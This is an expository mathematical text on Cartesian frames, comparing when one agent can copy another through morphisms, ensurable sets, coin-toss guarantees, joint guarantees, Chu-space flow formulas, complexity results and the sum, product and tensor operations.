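Two rows are complementary if they differ in every column. Over two worlds, there is a morphism from M to D exactly when D has two complementary rows. We have just seen why D needs them. Conversely, if b₀ and b₁ are complementary rows of D, we can map heads to b₀, tails to b₁, and each state f of D to the column of M whose heads entry is b₀⋆f. The tails entry in that column is the other world, which is b₁⋆f, so these maps form a morphism.

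### Finer comparisons of the same kind

Since any superset of an ensurable set is also ensurable, a list of ensurable sets doesn't record exactly which outcomes each option leaves open. This lost information might seem to explain why an agent can match another's guarantees and still be unable to copy it. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) studies both the ensurable sets ("alpha powers") and the exact row sets ("actual powers").

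They illustrate the difference with two robots, a and b, that control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to b. In one scenario delegation works, and in the other it is broken and the gate closes by default:

| Robot a's option | b sends "open" | b sends "close" |
|---|---|---|
| **open** | open | open |
| **close** | closed | closed |
| **delegate (working)** | open | closed |
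| **delegate (broken)** | closed | closed |

Each robot has the same guarantees in both scenarios, but robot a has an option that can lead to either outcome only when delegation works. Chen and colleagues count this as a real difference in power, and it matters if we care about what an agent leaves to others. They mention a logic with an operator expressing that a group can guarantee one thing while leaving others able to bring about various alternatives.

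Exact row sets also don't determine whether one agent can copy another. The only row set in M, N or T is {x, y}, so these three agents tie on exact row sets as well. In the gate example, agents with different row sets can copy each other. When delegation is broken, robot a can copy its counterpart in the working scenario by treating both of b's signals as "open" there, so that delegating has the same result as opening. When delegation works, robot a can copy its counterpart in the broken scenario by closing the gate whenever the counterpart would delegate.

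The strictest comparison in *A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* works with individual cells of the two matrices. Two games are "strategic form equivalent" if we can pair their cells, using each cell at least once, so that paired cells contain the same outcome. In addition, if either player changes strategy in one game, the same player must be able to change strategy in the other so that the resulting cells are also paired.

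M and T also pass this test if we pair every x cell of M with every x cell of T, and every y cell of M with every y cell of T. Every row and column of both matrices contains both worlds, so a player who can reach a world by changing strategy in one game can also reach it in the other. Two games can therefore be equivalent by this standard even though neither agent can copy the other. The difference is again timing, because a player's reply in the test can depend on the cell where the change started, while a morphism has to fix in advance which row answers which row and which column stands in for which column.

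Another example in the same paper shows that copying can be possible in only one direction. It uses the same two games as the counterexample from Demangeon and colleagues, with Alice as the opponent and the outcomes numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead of p, q and r. Alice moves before Bob in the first game and after him in the second. Her rows are (1, 1) and (2, 3) in the first game, and (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 3) in the second. Each player has the same guarantees in both games. Alice in the second game can copy Alice in the first, because she has both of the first game's rows. Alice in the first game cannot copy Alice in the second. If we use one column of the second game twice, some row becomes (2, 2) or (3, 3), and if we use both columns, some row becomes (1, 3) or (3, 1). The first game has none of these rows.

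| Frames | Same guarantees for both sides | Same exact row sets and column sets | Who can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and N | no | no | only M's agent |
| M and T | yes | yes | neither agent |
| the two gate scenarios | yes | no | both agents |
| Alice's two games | yes | no | only Alice in the second game |

### Letting the agent toss coins

If the player in Matching Pennies tosses her coin instead of choosing a side, the coins match with probability 1/2 whatever the other player does. The bystander can't do anything like this, but the player's advantage can't be seen by looking at her options one at a time. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (2008), a paper on comparing games for use in verification, explains that such mixed moves help because they prevent the adversary from tailoring its response to the move actually played. This raises the question of how high a probability of success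 the agent can guarantee.

Suppose the agent picks each option a with probability p(a), and the environment may know these probabilities but not the result of the toss. With χ(w) equal to 1 when w is in S and 0 otherwise, the highest probability of S that the agent can guarantee is

max over p of (min over e of Σₐ p(a)χ(a·e)).

In M, if the player shows heads with probability p, the coins match with probability p against heads and 1 − p against tails. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, which the player reaches by setting p = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for y. In N the agent has nothing to randomise, and the environment can pick the column with the unwanted world, so both guaranteed probabilities are 0.

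In T, suppose the agent hides in a, b and c with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. It stays hidden with probability 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂ or 1 − p₃, depending on where the environment searches. These add up to 2, so the smallest is at most 2/3, and the agent can guarantee a 2/3 chance of staying hidden by choosing each place with equal probability. If it wanted to be found, its chance of success would be p₁, p₂ or p₃. These add up to 1, so it could guarantee at most a 1/3 chance.

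| Frame | Guaranteed probability of x | Guaranteed probability of y |
|---|---|---|
| N (bystander) | 0 | 0 |
| M (Matching Pennies) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T (three hiding places) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

These numbers rule out copying in the cases that the earlier comparisons missed, because copying also preserves the probabilities an agent can guarantee by tossing coins. Suppose (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, and C's agent has a mix of options that guarantees S with probability at least r. D's agent can make the same toss and play g(a) whenever C's agent would play a. In any state f, each g(a) leads to the same world as a does in the state h(f), so S has the same probability as under the original mix in h(f), which is at least r. The bystander therefore can't copy the player, because the bystander's probability is 0 and the player's is 1/2. T's agent does worse than M's on y and better on x, so neither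 can copy the other.

With coin tosses, we also don't need to compare the environments separately, at least in finite frames with at least one row and one column. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest probability of S that the agent can guarantee and the highest probability of W∖S that the environment can guarantee add up to 1. So if D's agent does at least as well as C's on every set, D's environment does no better than C's on any set.

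The agent's number for S is 1 exactly when it can ensure S without tossing coins, since every option it uses must then lead only to outcomes in S. The number is 0 exactly when the environment can ensure W∖S. The comparison without coins therefore shows only whether the number is 1, 0 or in between, and for x it puts M and T in the same group.

None of this requires probabilities for the environment states. The only randomness is the agent's own toss, and the worst column can still occur. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the effect of adding probabilities for the environment states to future work.

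### Matching the odds without copying

Coin tosses don't close the gap completely. Write the sequence x, x, y, x, y, y in a row, and form each further row by moving the first entry to the end:

| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **q₁** | x | x | y | x | y | y |
| **q₂** | x | y | x | y | y | x |
| **q₃** | y | x | y | y | x | x |
| **q₄** | x | y | y | x | x | y |
| **q₅** | y | y | x | x | y | x |
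| **q₆** | y | x | x | y | x | y |

Each row and each column contains three x's and three y's. If the agent rolls a die to pick its row, x has probability 1/2 in every column. The agent can't guarantee more, because the environment could also roll a die, and x would then have probability 1/2 in every row. The same holds for y. So Q has the same guarantees as M for both the agent and the environment, whether or not they randomize.

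But Q has no two complementary rows, so there is no morphism from M to Q. If we read any row from left to right, returning to the start when it ends, the steps from each x to the next have lengths 1, 2 and 3, in that cyclic order. The steps from each y to the next have the cyclic order 1, 3, 2. If two rows were complementary, one would have its x's where the other has its y's, so the steps between its x's would be in the order 1, 3, 2, which no row of Q has. There is no morphism from Q to M either, because that would need two complementary columns in Q, and Q's columns are the same sequences as its rows.

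An agent with strictly better guarantees than the player in Matching Pennies may still be unable to copy it. Suppose we give T's agent a fourth option, surrender, which leads to y wherever the environment searches. The agent can now guarantee y with certainty, and it can still guarantee x with probability 2/3 by ignoring the new option. The player can guarantee each with probability only 1/2. But copying the player requires a pair of complementary rows, and the enlarged frame still has none. The complement of surrender would be an option that always leads to x, and the agent has no such option.

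A stricter test that allows random choices doesn't distinguish M from Q either. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) extends the alternating simulation of Alur and colleagues to mixed moves. Over one round, with worlds as outcomes, D simulates C under its definition when for every mix of C's options there is a mix of D's options such that, for every mix of D's states, some mix of C's states gives each world the same probability in both frames. M and Q simulate each other in this sense. To match any mix of options in one frame, the agent of the other can choose all its options with equal probability, which gives x probability 1/2 whatever its environment does. Choosing all the states of the first frame with equal probability then gives x probability 1/2 there too.

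That last mix of states is the same for every option, so the order of the quantifiers isn't an obstacle this time, and a randomised translation from M to Q succeeds. It replaces each of the player's options with a roll of the die in Q, and each state of Q with a fair coin flip by the other player in M. For every option a of M and every state f of Q, x has probability 1/2 whether we play the translation of a against f or a itself against the translation of f.

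If we care only about the odds, Q's agent can fully replace the player, because it can guarantee the same expected payoff for any utility function on x and y. But a morphism in Garrabrant's sense has to reproduce the exact world in every state, and no translation from M to Q does that. The randomised version also uses the same die roll for heads and tails, so Q's agent doesn't need to know which side the player would have shown. In Matching Pennies, exactly one of the player's two options leads to a match, whatever the other player does. The die roll doesn't preserve this fact, and we have to compare such facts about several options in the same state to test for exact copying.

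## What must be compared, beyond single guarantees, to settle whether copying is possible?

Single guarantees leave out how the results of several options compare in the same state. For some agents, single guarantees are still enough to settle whether copying is possible, and we can say exactly which agents these are.

### When the environment moves second

Given a frame C, let C′ be the frame with the same options in which the environment moves second. After the agent picks an option a, the environment can select any world in that option's row set R(a). Each environment state of C′ is a plan φ that specifies a world φ(a) in R(a) for every option a. If the agent picks a, the outcome is φ(a).

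If the weather in the blind umbrella frame C₁ can wait until the agent has decided about its umbrella, we get this frame:

| C₁′ | rain | rain only with umbrella | rain only without umbrella | sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | ur | us | us |
| **n** | nr | ns | nr | ns |

The outer two columns are those of C₁. In the inner two, the weather depends on the umbrella, which never happens in C₁.

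C′ has the same row sets as C, because for every world in R(a) some plan names that world for a. (If C has options but no environment states, there are no plans, and the row sets of C′ are empty too.) The two frames therefore have the same ensurable sets. The theorem is that

Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D) exactly when there is a morphism from C′ to D.

Suppose first that there is such a morphism. Then D's agent can ensure everything that the agent of C′ can, which is everything that C's agent can.

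Conversely, suppose Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D). By the row test, we can choose for each option a of C an option g(a) of D with R(g(a)) ⊆ R(a). For each state f of D, let h(f) be the plan that assigns g(a)⋆f to each option a. This is a legitimate plan because g(a)⋆f is in R(g(a)) ⊆ R(a). Under h(f), option a leads to g(a)⋆f, as the equation for a morphism requires.

As an example, consider a place where it either rains regardless or rains only on people without umbrellas:

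| V | rain | rain only without umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | nr |

V's row sets are {ur, us} and {nr}, so V ranks strictly above C₁. The construction in the proof gives a morphism from C₁′ to V that sends u to u, n to n, and each column of V to the column of C₁′ with the same name. But V's agent can't copy C₁. The options that answer u and n would have to be u and n respectively, so V's second column would be us, nr, which is not a column of C₁.

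Garrabrant builds frames like C′ with an operation called the sum. In a sum, the agent chooses which of several games to play, and the environment must have a reply ready for each. C′ is the sum of the one-option frames for C's row sets, and the test frame 2_S for control is the sum of the one-option frames for S and W∖S. Writing C′ as a sum gives a second proof of the theorem, because a morphism from a sum to D amounts to one morphism from each part, and a morphism from the one-option frame for R(a) to D exists exactly when D's agent can ensure R(a).

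### When single guarantees are enough

For a given frame C, matching guarantees is enough for copying exactly when there is a morphism from C to C′. The condition is necessary because the agent of C′ has all of C's guarantees, so if matching them is enough, there must be a morphism from C to C′. It is sufficient because if D ranks at least as high as C, there is a morphism from C′ to D, and composing it with the one from C to C′ gives a morphism from C to D.

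Of the seven collapsed matrices over two worlds with at most two rows and two columns, only Matching Pennies changes when its environment moves second. In the other six, every combination of worlds from the row sets is already a column, so C′ is the same as C. Any agent that matches the guarantees of an agent in one of these six can therefore copy that agent. This is why, in all five pairs without a morphism in the earlier count of small frames, the agent to be copied was the player in Matching Pennies.

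M′ has two columns that M lacks, one in which both of the player's options lead to x and one in which both lead to y. In M′ the other player sees how the player's coin lands before showing their own, so tossing it, which guaranteed her a match with probability 1/2 in M, now guarantees nothing.

The condition can also hold when C′ is much larger than C. The chess player whose opponent may refuse to play and the agent with a promise of x can copy each other. So any agent that can ensure {x} can also copy the chess player, however many strategies she has.

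C′ is more useful for proofs than for calculation. If C has 100 options that can each lead to ten worlds, C′ has 10¹⁰⁰ columns, and the row test gives the same answer without them.

### Joint guarantees

When there is no morphism from C to C′, C's columns contain information that its row sets don't. To state it, let J be a set of lists of j worlds. An agent has the joint guarantee J if it has options a₁, …, aⱼ, not necessarily different, such that

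(a₁·e, …, aⱼ·e) is in J for every environment state e.

With j = 1, this is the definition of an ensurable set. With j = 2, a joint guarantee can require that two options always lead to different worlds, or that one always leads to a world at least as good as the other's. In C₁, the lists (ur, nr) and (us, ns) form a joint guarantee, which means that the weather would have been the same if the agent had made the other choice. Neither C₁′ nor V has this joint guarantee.

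One joint guarantee is enough to settle whether copying is possible. Let a₁, …, aₖ be all the options of C. Then

there is a morphism from C to D exactly when D has options b₁, …, bₖ, repeats allowed, such that (b₁⋆f, …, bₖ⋆f) is a column of C for every state f of D.

Suppose (g, h) is a morphism, and let bᵢ = g(aᵢ). Then bᵢ⋆f = aᵢ·h(f) for every i, so the list is the column of C for the state h(f). Conversely, suppose D has such options. Let g(aᵢ) = bᵢ, and let h(f) be any state of C whose column is the list for f. Then g(aᵢ)⋆f = aᵢ·h(f) for every i, so (g, h) is a morphism. The same proof works for infinitely many options if we allow infinite lists.

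D's agent can therefore copy C if and only if it has every joint guarantee that C's agent has. A morphism preserves them all, since we can replace each option a in a joint guarantee with g(a). Conversely, the set of C's columns is one of C's joint guarantees, and the theorem shows that D's agent can copy C if it has that one.

For Matching Pennies, the columns are (x, y) and (y, x), so the theorem requires two complementary rows, which is the test that T and Q failed. For C′, the columns are all the lists whose i-th entry is in R(aᵢ). Since the entries can be combined freely, the condition on b₁, …, bₖ splits into a separate condition R(bᵢ) ⊆ R(aᵢ) for each i, which is the row test.

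A joint guarantee is harder to observe than a single guarantee because it usually concerns several options, of which the agent can take only one. If an option leads to a world outside S, we know it doesn't guarantee S. But no single round of Matching Pennies could refute the claim that showing the other side would have reversed the result. Joint guarantees still have practical consequences, since the player's 1/2 chance of a match in M depends on one.

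### Why comparing pairs of options isn't enough

We might hope to avoid long lists by comparing only two options at a time. This frame shows that pairs aren't enough:

| P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p₁** | x | x | y | y |
| **p₂** | x | y | x | y |
| **p₃** | x | y | y | x |

For any two of P's options, all four combinations of x and y occur, so a pair places no restriction on the options that answer it. If we delete one of P's three rows, any agent with at least one option in a frame over x and y can copy P's agent.

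All three options together do have a joint guarantee, because an even number of them lead to y in every column. The player in Matching Pennies can't give the same guarantee, since she would have to list three options, repeats allowed, so that an even number lead to y in each state. Each of her options leads to y in exactly one of the two states, so the counts for the two states add up to 3 and one of them must be odd.

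The same argument works for any odd number k of options, if the columns are all the lists with an even number of y's. Any k − 1 of the options can lead to any combination of worlds, and the player in Matching Pennies still can't copy all k. So no group size settles every case.

### Which statements do morphisms preserve?

Logicians have studied the same question for Chu spaces, whose morphisms are usually called Chu transforms. Continuous maps between topological spaces are one example. In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, van Benthem (2000) asks exactly which statements about a Chu space remain true after a transform. He considers spaces with two kinds of elements and a relation between them. For a frame over two worlds x and y, the elements are options and environment states, and we can let R(a, e) mean that a·e = x.

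A flow formula is a statement built from R(a, e) and its negation using "and", "or", "some option" and "every environment state". It can't contain "every option" or "some environment state". Here are three examples:

- **The agent can ensure {x}:** ∃a ∀e R(a, e).
- **In every state, some option leads to x:** ∀e ∃a R(a, e).
- **Two options are complementary:** ∃a₁ ∃a₂ ∀e [(R(a₁, e) ∧ ¬R(a₂, e)) ∨ (¬R(a₁, e) ∧ R(a₂, e))].

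The second means that the environment can't ensure {y}, so flow formulas also cover the comparison of environments. The third is the joint guarantee of Matching Pennies, which holds for M but not for N, T or Q.

Morphisms preserve flow formulas because the two maps run in opposite directions. If some option of C has a property, its image under g has the corresponding property in D. If a statement holds for every state of C, it holds for every h(f), so its counterpart holds for every state f of D.

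Van Benthem's main theorem implies the converse, that any first-order statement preserved by all Chu transforms is equivalent to a flow formula. A first-order statement has finite length and may refer to "some" or "every" option or state, but not to arbitrary sets of them.

He also proves that for finite spaces, there is a transform from C to D exactly when every flow formula without free variables that is true of C is true of D. *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory* (2018) describes such a transform as a channel that carries this information from one space to the other. Van Benthem constructs the transform one value at a time, at each step choosing a match that keeps all the flow formulas true. The theorem on joint guarantees shows that one formula is enough for each finite C:

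∃a₁ … ∃aₖ ∀e: the outcomes of a₁, …, aₖ in state e form a column of C.

We can write the last part with "and" and "or", so this is a flow formula. For M, it is the formula for two complementary options.

In *Ah, Chu!*, a letter to van Benthem, Solomon Feferman gives another proof of the main theorem. He considers only the simplest transforms, in which D is C with some rows added and some columns removed, and shows that any first-order statement that all of these preserve is equivalent to a flow formula. Garrabrant uses the same transforms to explain why a morphism makes D's agent at least as strong as C's.

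Feferman's flow formulas can also express that two options are the same or different. *Properties Preserved by Classes of Chu Transforms* (Parente, 2024) allows only "the same" for options, since g can send two different options to one. For environment states, it allows only "different".

### Using flow formulas to describe options

Flow formulas can sometimes identify individual options, which helps in looking for morphisms. Van Benthem illustrates this with a space constructed by Vaughan Pratt, shown here as a frame:

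| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | x | y | x | x |
| **a₂** | y | x | y | x |
| **a₃** | y | y | x | y |
| **a₄** | y | y | y | x |

Gordon Plotkin and Pratt showed that the only morphism from this frame to itself leaves everything in place. Van Benthem explains this by giving each option a description that fits no other option. For example, a₃ and a₄ never lead to x in the same state, and they lead to x only in states where a₁ does too. Only a₁ has such a pair. This description can be written as a flow formula, so a morphism from the frame to itself must send a₁ to an option that fits it, and only a₁ does.

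For two different frames, the same reasoning narrows down the candidates for g(a), because g(a) must have every property of a that a flow formula can express.

### What morphisms can lose

For example, morphisms don't always preserve observability. Its definition refers to every pair of options, so it isn't a flow formula. It also can't be rewritten as one, because the agent of the handshake frame H can copy the agent of 1_{x} but, unlike that agent, can't observe {x}.

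Van Benthem remarked that formulas can also use "every option" if g is surjective, meaning that each of D's options is the image under g of at least one of C's. Parente proves this and its converse, that any first-order statement preserved by all surjective transforms is equivalent to a formula of this larger kind. Surjective morphisms therefore preserve observability. The morphism from 1_{x} to H isn't surjective, because "offer" isn't the image of any option of 1_{x}.

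Parente's main theorem is about a weaker requirement called density. A morphism is dense if, in any state of D where some option leads to x, at least one option that g uses also leads to x. Dense morphisms preserve flow formulas that also contain the phrase "no option leads to x in this state", and the converse again holds for first-order statements.

If R instead means "leads to y", the morphism from 1_{x} to H isn't dense, because when the environment accepts, offering leads to y and withholding doesn't. The morphism therefore fails to preserve the statement that no option ever leads to y, which is true of 1_{x} and false of H.

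### More than two worlds

Van Benthem and Parente state their theorems for two-valued spaces, which correspond to frames over two worlds. Van Benthem mentions that Chu spaces can have any number of values, and Feferman lists the many-valued case as a question for further work. The theorem on joint guarantees holds for any number of worlds, because its proof doesn't depend on that number.

A natural way to apply the two-valued results to a larger W is to choose a set S and record only whether each outcome is in S. But D's agent may be able to copy C's for every choice of S and still be unable to copy C itself. Here is an example with three worlds:

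| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z₁** | p | q | r |
| **z₂** | q | r | p |

| Y | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | p | q |
| **y₂** | q | p |

Z's columns are (p, q), (q, r) and (r, p). Y's agent can't copy Z's agent. If it answers z₁ and z₂ with two different options of Y, it produces the list (q, p) in one of the states. If it answers both with the same option, it produces (p, p). Neither list is a column of Z.

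Now suppose we record only whether the outcome is p. Z's columns become (yes, no), (no, no) and (no, yes). If we answer z₁ with y₁ and z₂ with y₂, Y's columns become (yes, no) and (no, yes), so copying succeeds. The same answers work if we record only whether the outcome is q. If we record only whether it is r, both of Y's columns become (no, no), which is also a column of Z. The remaining sets are complements of these three, apart from ∅ and W, for which every outcome gets the same record.

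We can instead keep the worlds distinct by using a separate relation for each one. If W is finite, the single formula above still decides whether a morphism exists between finite frames, but the converse theorems about all first-order statements would need new proofs.

### How hard is the comparison?

Suppose D has p rows and q columns. To match a given group of j options of C, we can try all pʲ lists of D's options and check each one in q states. For j = 1, this is part of the row test, and for any fixed j it takes polynomial time. If D has 100 rows and 100 columns and C has two options, there are at most 10,000 lists and a million column lookups. But if C has 100 options, there are 100¹⁰⁰ lists.

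The colouring proof showed that the general problem is NP-complete, as Garrabrant had suspected. If we transpose the proof's two frames, each link of the network becomes an option that has to be matched, and the difficulty is in matching them all at once. Three colours aren't enough for four points that are all linked to each other, but they are enough if we remove any one of the six links. Copying is therefore possible if we delete any one of the six link options, but not if we keep them all.

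In this proof, the number of worlds grows with the network, but the problem is NP-complete even with only two worlds. We can show this with the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to each other. We can represent a network as a frame with an option for each point and an environment state for each link. An option leads to world x if its point is an end of the link and to world y otherwise. Parente represents networks in almost the same way, but adds a column in which every entry is y.

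Let C be the frame for the network we want to search, and let k be at least 3. Let D be the frame for k points all linked to each other, with an extra option that always leads to y. For k = 3, D is the hiding game T with the option to surrender.

Suppose (g, h) is a morphism from C to D. For any two of D's points i and j, let f be the state for the link between them. In the state h(f), exactly two of C's options lead to x, because a link has two ends. So g sends exactly two of C's points to i or j. If nᵢ is the number of points that g sends to i, then

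nᵢ + nⱼ = 2 for every pair i, j.

With at least three points, all these numbers must be equal, so each is 1. The links h(f) therefore connect every pair of the k points of C that g sends to D's points. Conversely, if C's network contains k points that are all linked to each other, g can send them to D's k points and all the others to the extra option, while h sends each of D's links to the corresponding link in C.

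Finding a morphism between frames over two worlds is therefore at least as hard as the clique problem, which is NP-complete. The row test does not help. D's agent can ensure {y} with its extra option, so D passes the test unless some point of C is an end of every link, in which case no three points are all linked to each other.

The nearest published result appears to be a theorem in *Ordinal Motifs in Lattices* (Hirth, Stumme and colleagues, 2023). The paper is about tables that record which objects have which attributes, such as which spices go with which meals. An extent is the set of all objects that share some chosen attributes. A scale-measure maps the objects of one table to those of another so that, for every extent of the second table, the objects mapped into it form an extent of the first. A scale-measure is equivalent to a morphism between two frames over two worlds, with objects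 as options and extents as environment states.

Hirth and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some scale-measure reaches every object of the second table. Their proof uses the problem of finding a copy of one network inside another, which includes the clique problem as a special case. They require the map to reach every object because otherwise it could always send everything to a single object. Garrabrant's morphisms don't have to reach every option, so this theorem doesn't settle his conjecture directly.

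A morphism is a short proof that D's agent can copy C's, and a single guarantee that C has and D lacks is a short proof that it can't. If D has all of C's single guarantees and there is still no morphism, there may be no short proof that copying is impossible. If such a proof always existed, every problem in NP would also have short, quickly checkable proofs for the answer "no", which most complexity theorists think is unlikely.

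## Does the ranking survive when agents are combined, constrained or redescribed?

Suppose D ranks at least as high as C. We might then give both agents another game to choose from, hold them to the same commitment, put them on a team with the same partner or describe their worlds in less detail. The ranking survives some of these changes, but two agents of equal rank may no longer rank equally after they receive the same promise or the same teammate.

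### Choosing between games

As we have seen, the agent of a sum C ⊕ D chooses which of two games to play. In the product C & D, the environment chooses. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the two frames look like this:

| | Options | Environment states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C ⊕ D** | every a in A and every b in B | pairs (e, f) | a·e if the agent picks a, b⋆f if it picks b |
| **C & D** | pairs (a, b) | every e in E and every f in F | a·e in state e, b⋆f in state f |

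Each option of a product has to be a plan for both games, because either may come up, just as each state of a sum has to specify the environment's part in both. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Rebecca can play chess or put her plate on the chessboard and have lunch. The Rebecca who can choose between the two is the sum of Rebecca the chess player and Rebecca the eater.

We can also build umbrella frames this way from two smaller frames, one in which it is raining, with outcomes ur and nr, and one in which it is sunny, with outcomes us and ns. Each has two options and one environment state. Garrabrant shows in his slides that their product is C₂, in which the agent sees the weather first. In their sum, the agent also picks the weather, so there is one environment state and the four options lead to ur, nr, us and ns.

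### Unions and intersections

Garrabrant proves that

Ensure(C & D) = Ensure(C) ∩ Ensure(D),

and that, unless C or D is the null frame, which has no options and no environment states,

Ensure(C ⊕ D) = Ensure(C) ∪ Ensure(D).

He uses morphisms, but row sets give a shorter proof. In the product, the row set of (a, b) is R(a) ∪ R(b). This union lies inside S exactly when R(a) and R(b) both do, so the agent can ensure S in the product exactly when it can ensure S in both frames.

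If both frames have environment states, every option keeps its row set in the sum. The sum's agent can therefore ensure S exactly when some option in one of the two frames has a row set inside S. This still holds if D has options but no environment states, because the sum then has no environment states either, and the agents of D and of the sum can both ensure every set.

It fails when D is null and C has at least one option and one environment state. The sum then has C's options but no environment states, so its agent can ensure even ∅, which neither original agent could. The null frame ties with 0, since neither agent can ensure anything, but C ⊕ 0 is C. Garrabrant advises against thinking of null as a real frame.

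If we exclude the frame null, the ranks of C and D determine the ranks of their sum, C ⊕ D, and their product, C & D. If D ranks at least as high as C, then D ⊕ K ranks at least as high as C ⊕ K for any other frame K, and the same holds for products. The sum has the lowest rank that is at least as high as both C's and D's, and the product has the highest rank that is no higher than either. The best worst-case payoff is the larger of v(C, u) and v(D, u) in the sum and the smaller of the two in the product.

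### The corrected claim about control

The controllable sets of a product are also an intersection, because S and W∖S must both be ensurable in both games. Garrabrant's post originally claimed that the controllable sets of a sum are a union, provided neither frame is null. In a comment, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two frames over x and y. One is the handshake frame H, and the other is H with x and y exchanged. Here is their sum, in which each column gives the environment's reply in H and then its reply in the other game:

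| | accept, accept | accept, refuse | refuse, accept | refuse, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **offer in H** | y | y | x | x |
| **withhold in H** | x | x | x | x |
| **offer in the other game** | x | y | x | y |
| **withhold in the other game** | y | y | y | y |

H's agent can ensure {x} but not {y}, and the other agent can ensure {y} but not {x}, so neither controls any set. The sum's agent can choose a row of x's or a row of y's, so it controls both sets. Garrabrant thanked Kumar, deleted the claim and attributed the error to the danger of "trivial" proofs.

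The test frame for control, 2_S = 1_S ⊕ 1_{W∖S}, is a smaller counterexample. If S is neither empty nor all of W, the agents of 1_S and 1_{W∖S} control nothing, but the agent of 2_S controls S because it can choose whether to ensure S or W∖S.

An agent controls S in C ⊕ D exactly when S is ensurable in C or D and W∖S is ensurable in C or D, not necessarily the same one. So sums don't preserve the ranking by controllable sets. For example, 1_{x} and 1_{y} tie because neither agent controls anything. Adding 1_{y} to each lets the first agent control whether the world is x or y, but the second still controls nothing.

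### Commitments and promises

A commitment by the agent deletes rows, which are its options. Having fewer options can't give the agent a new guarantee, so a commitment can't raise its rank. A promise from the environment deletes columns, which are environment states, and can't lower the agent's rank because every guarantee it had still holds.

The rank may also stay the same, as it does when the driver gives up the seaside road. With two roads, a promise that it won't rain gives her no new guarantee. Her row sets become {5, 7} and {5}, and both contain {5}, which she could already ensure. But a promise that it won't be cloudy raises her rank, because it lets her ensure {1, 7}.

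Every case of copying can be broken down into a promise and the undoing of a commitment. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, proves that a morphism from C to D exists exactly when we can turn C into D in two steps, up to biextensional equivalence. First the environment makes C's agent a promise, and then the agent gains options, which amounts to undoing a commitment. Suppose, for example, that a student can still cheat and also knows that her teacher is demanding. We get her frame from today's by deleting the column for a typical teacher and then adding the row for cheating. Neither step can lower an agent's rank, which is another reason why copying implies matching guarantees. No series of such steps leads from Matching Pennies to the bystander's frame, although their agents tie in the ranking.

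We can also ask what happens when two agents make the same commitment. In *cartesian frames definitions*, Commit_S(C) keeps only the options whose row sets lie inside S. An option guarantees U after this commitment exactly when it guaranteed both S and U before, so

U is ensurable in Commit_S(C) exactly when S ∩ U is ensurable in C.

If D ranks at least as high as C, it therefore still does after both agents commit to S.

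The opposite commitment, to give up every option that guarantees S, can leave agents of equal rank with different ranks. For example, the agents of H and 1_{x} have equal rank. If both give up every option that guarantees {x}, H's agent can still offer a handshake, but the agent of 1_{x} has no options left and can't ensure anything.

Promises can also separate agents. Suppose the player in Matching Pennies and the bystander are both promised that the environment won't be in any state that settles the outcome as x. This changes nothing for the player, because each of her columns contains both x and y. The bystander's frame loses its x column, leaving only y. He can now ensure {y}, so he ranks strictly above the player.

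### Members of a team

Garrabrant and colleagues call an agent after a commitment an "additive subagent" and a member of a team a "multiplicative subagent". An agent has fewer options after a commitment than before it. A team member's options are less refined than the team's, because each leaves part of the team's choice to others.

To define a team member, let X be the set of the member's options, Y the set of choices open to the rest of the team, and Z the set of states of the world outside the team. A function f gives the outcome f(x, y, z). The member's frame has the options X and the environment states Y × Z, and the team's frame has the options X × Y and the environment states Z. (Both frames may also be replaced with equivalent ones, which doesn't affect their ranks.)

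Suppose the member can ensure S with option x, so that f(x, y, z) is in S for every y and z. If the rest of the team has at least one option y in Y, the team can pick x and y together, and the outcome will be in S for every z. The team can therefore ensure everything the member can. If Y is empty, the team has no options and can't ensure anything, while the member has no environment states and can ensure everything if it has an option.

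The voting example in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* shows that a team can ensure or prevent outcomes that its members can't alone. Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority vote whether to have a party. Jack alone can't ensure or prevent the party, because Kate and Luke may both vote the other way, but Jack and Kate together can do either.

Some subagents are members of a team that has also made a commitment. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes a group of children who choose between playing baseball and playing football. Once they choose football, the group has made a commitment and become the football team, and Alice is a member of that team. Alice therefore ranks no higher than the team, and the team ranks no higher than the undecided group. The post proves that every subagent relation splits into these two steps, commitment and membership, so outside the degenerate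 case a subagent never ranks above the larger agent.

### The tensor

The tensor C ⊗ D combines two separate agents into a team, whereas so far we started with a team and picked out a member. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* compares the tensor with the sum and the product using the example of a supervisor of two robots, one for mining and one for drilling. In the sum, the supervisor decides which robot to take over. In the product, a human operator decides which robot the supervisor takes over. In the tensor, the supervisor controls both robots at once.

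The team's options are pairs (a, b) of an option of C and an option of D. Its environment states are the morphisms from C to the dual D\*, which are pairs of functions g from A to F and h from B to E with

a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for every a and b.

The team's outcome in that state is this common value. For C's agent, its partner's choice b is part of the environment and helps to determine the state h(b). For the partner, a likewise helps to determine the state g(a). The equation requires the outcome to be the same from both points of view.

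We can think of a state as a table with a world for each pair (a, b). The worlds must form a column of C when we fix b and vary a, and a column of D when we fix a and vary b. Every table that meets both conditions is a state of the team.

For example, let one agent decide whether to carry the umbrella if it rains, and the other decide the same if it is sunny:

| Rain agent | rain | sun with umbrella | sun without umbrella |
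|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | ns |
| **n** | nr | us | ns |

| Sun agent | sun | rain with umbrella | rain without umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | us | ur | nr |
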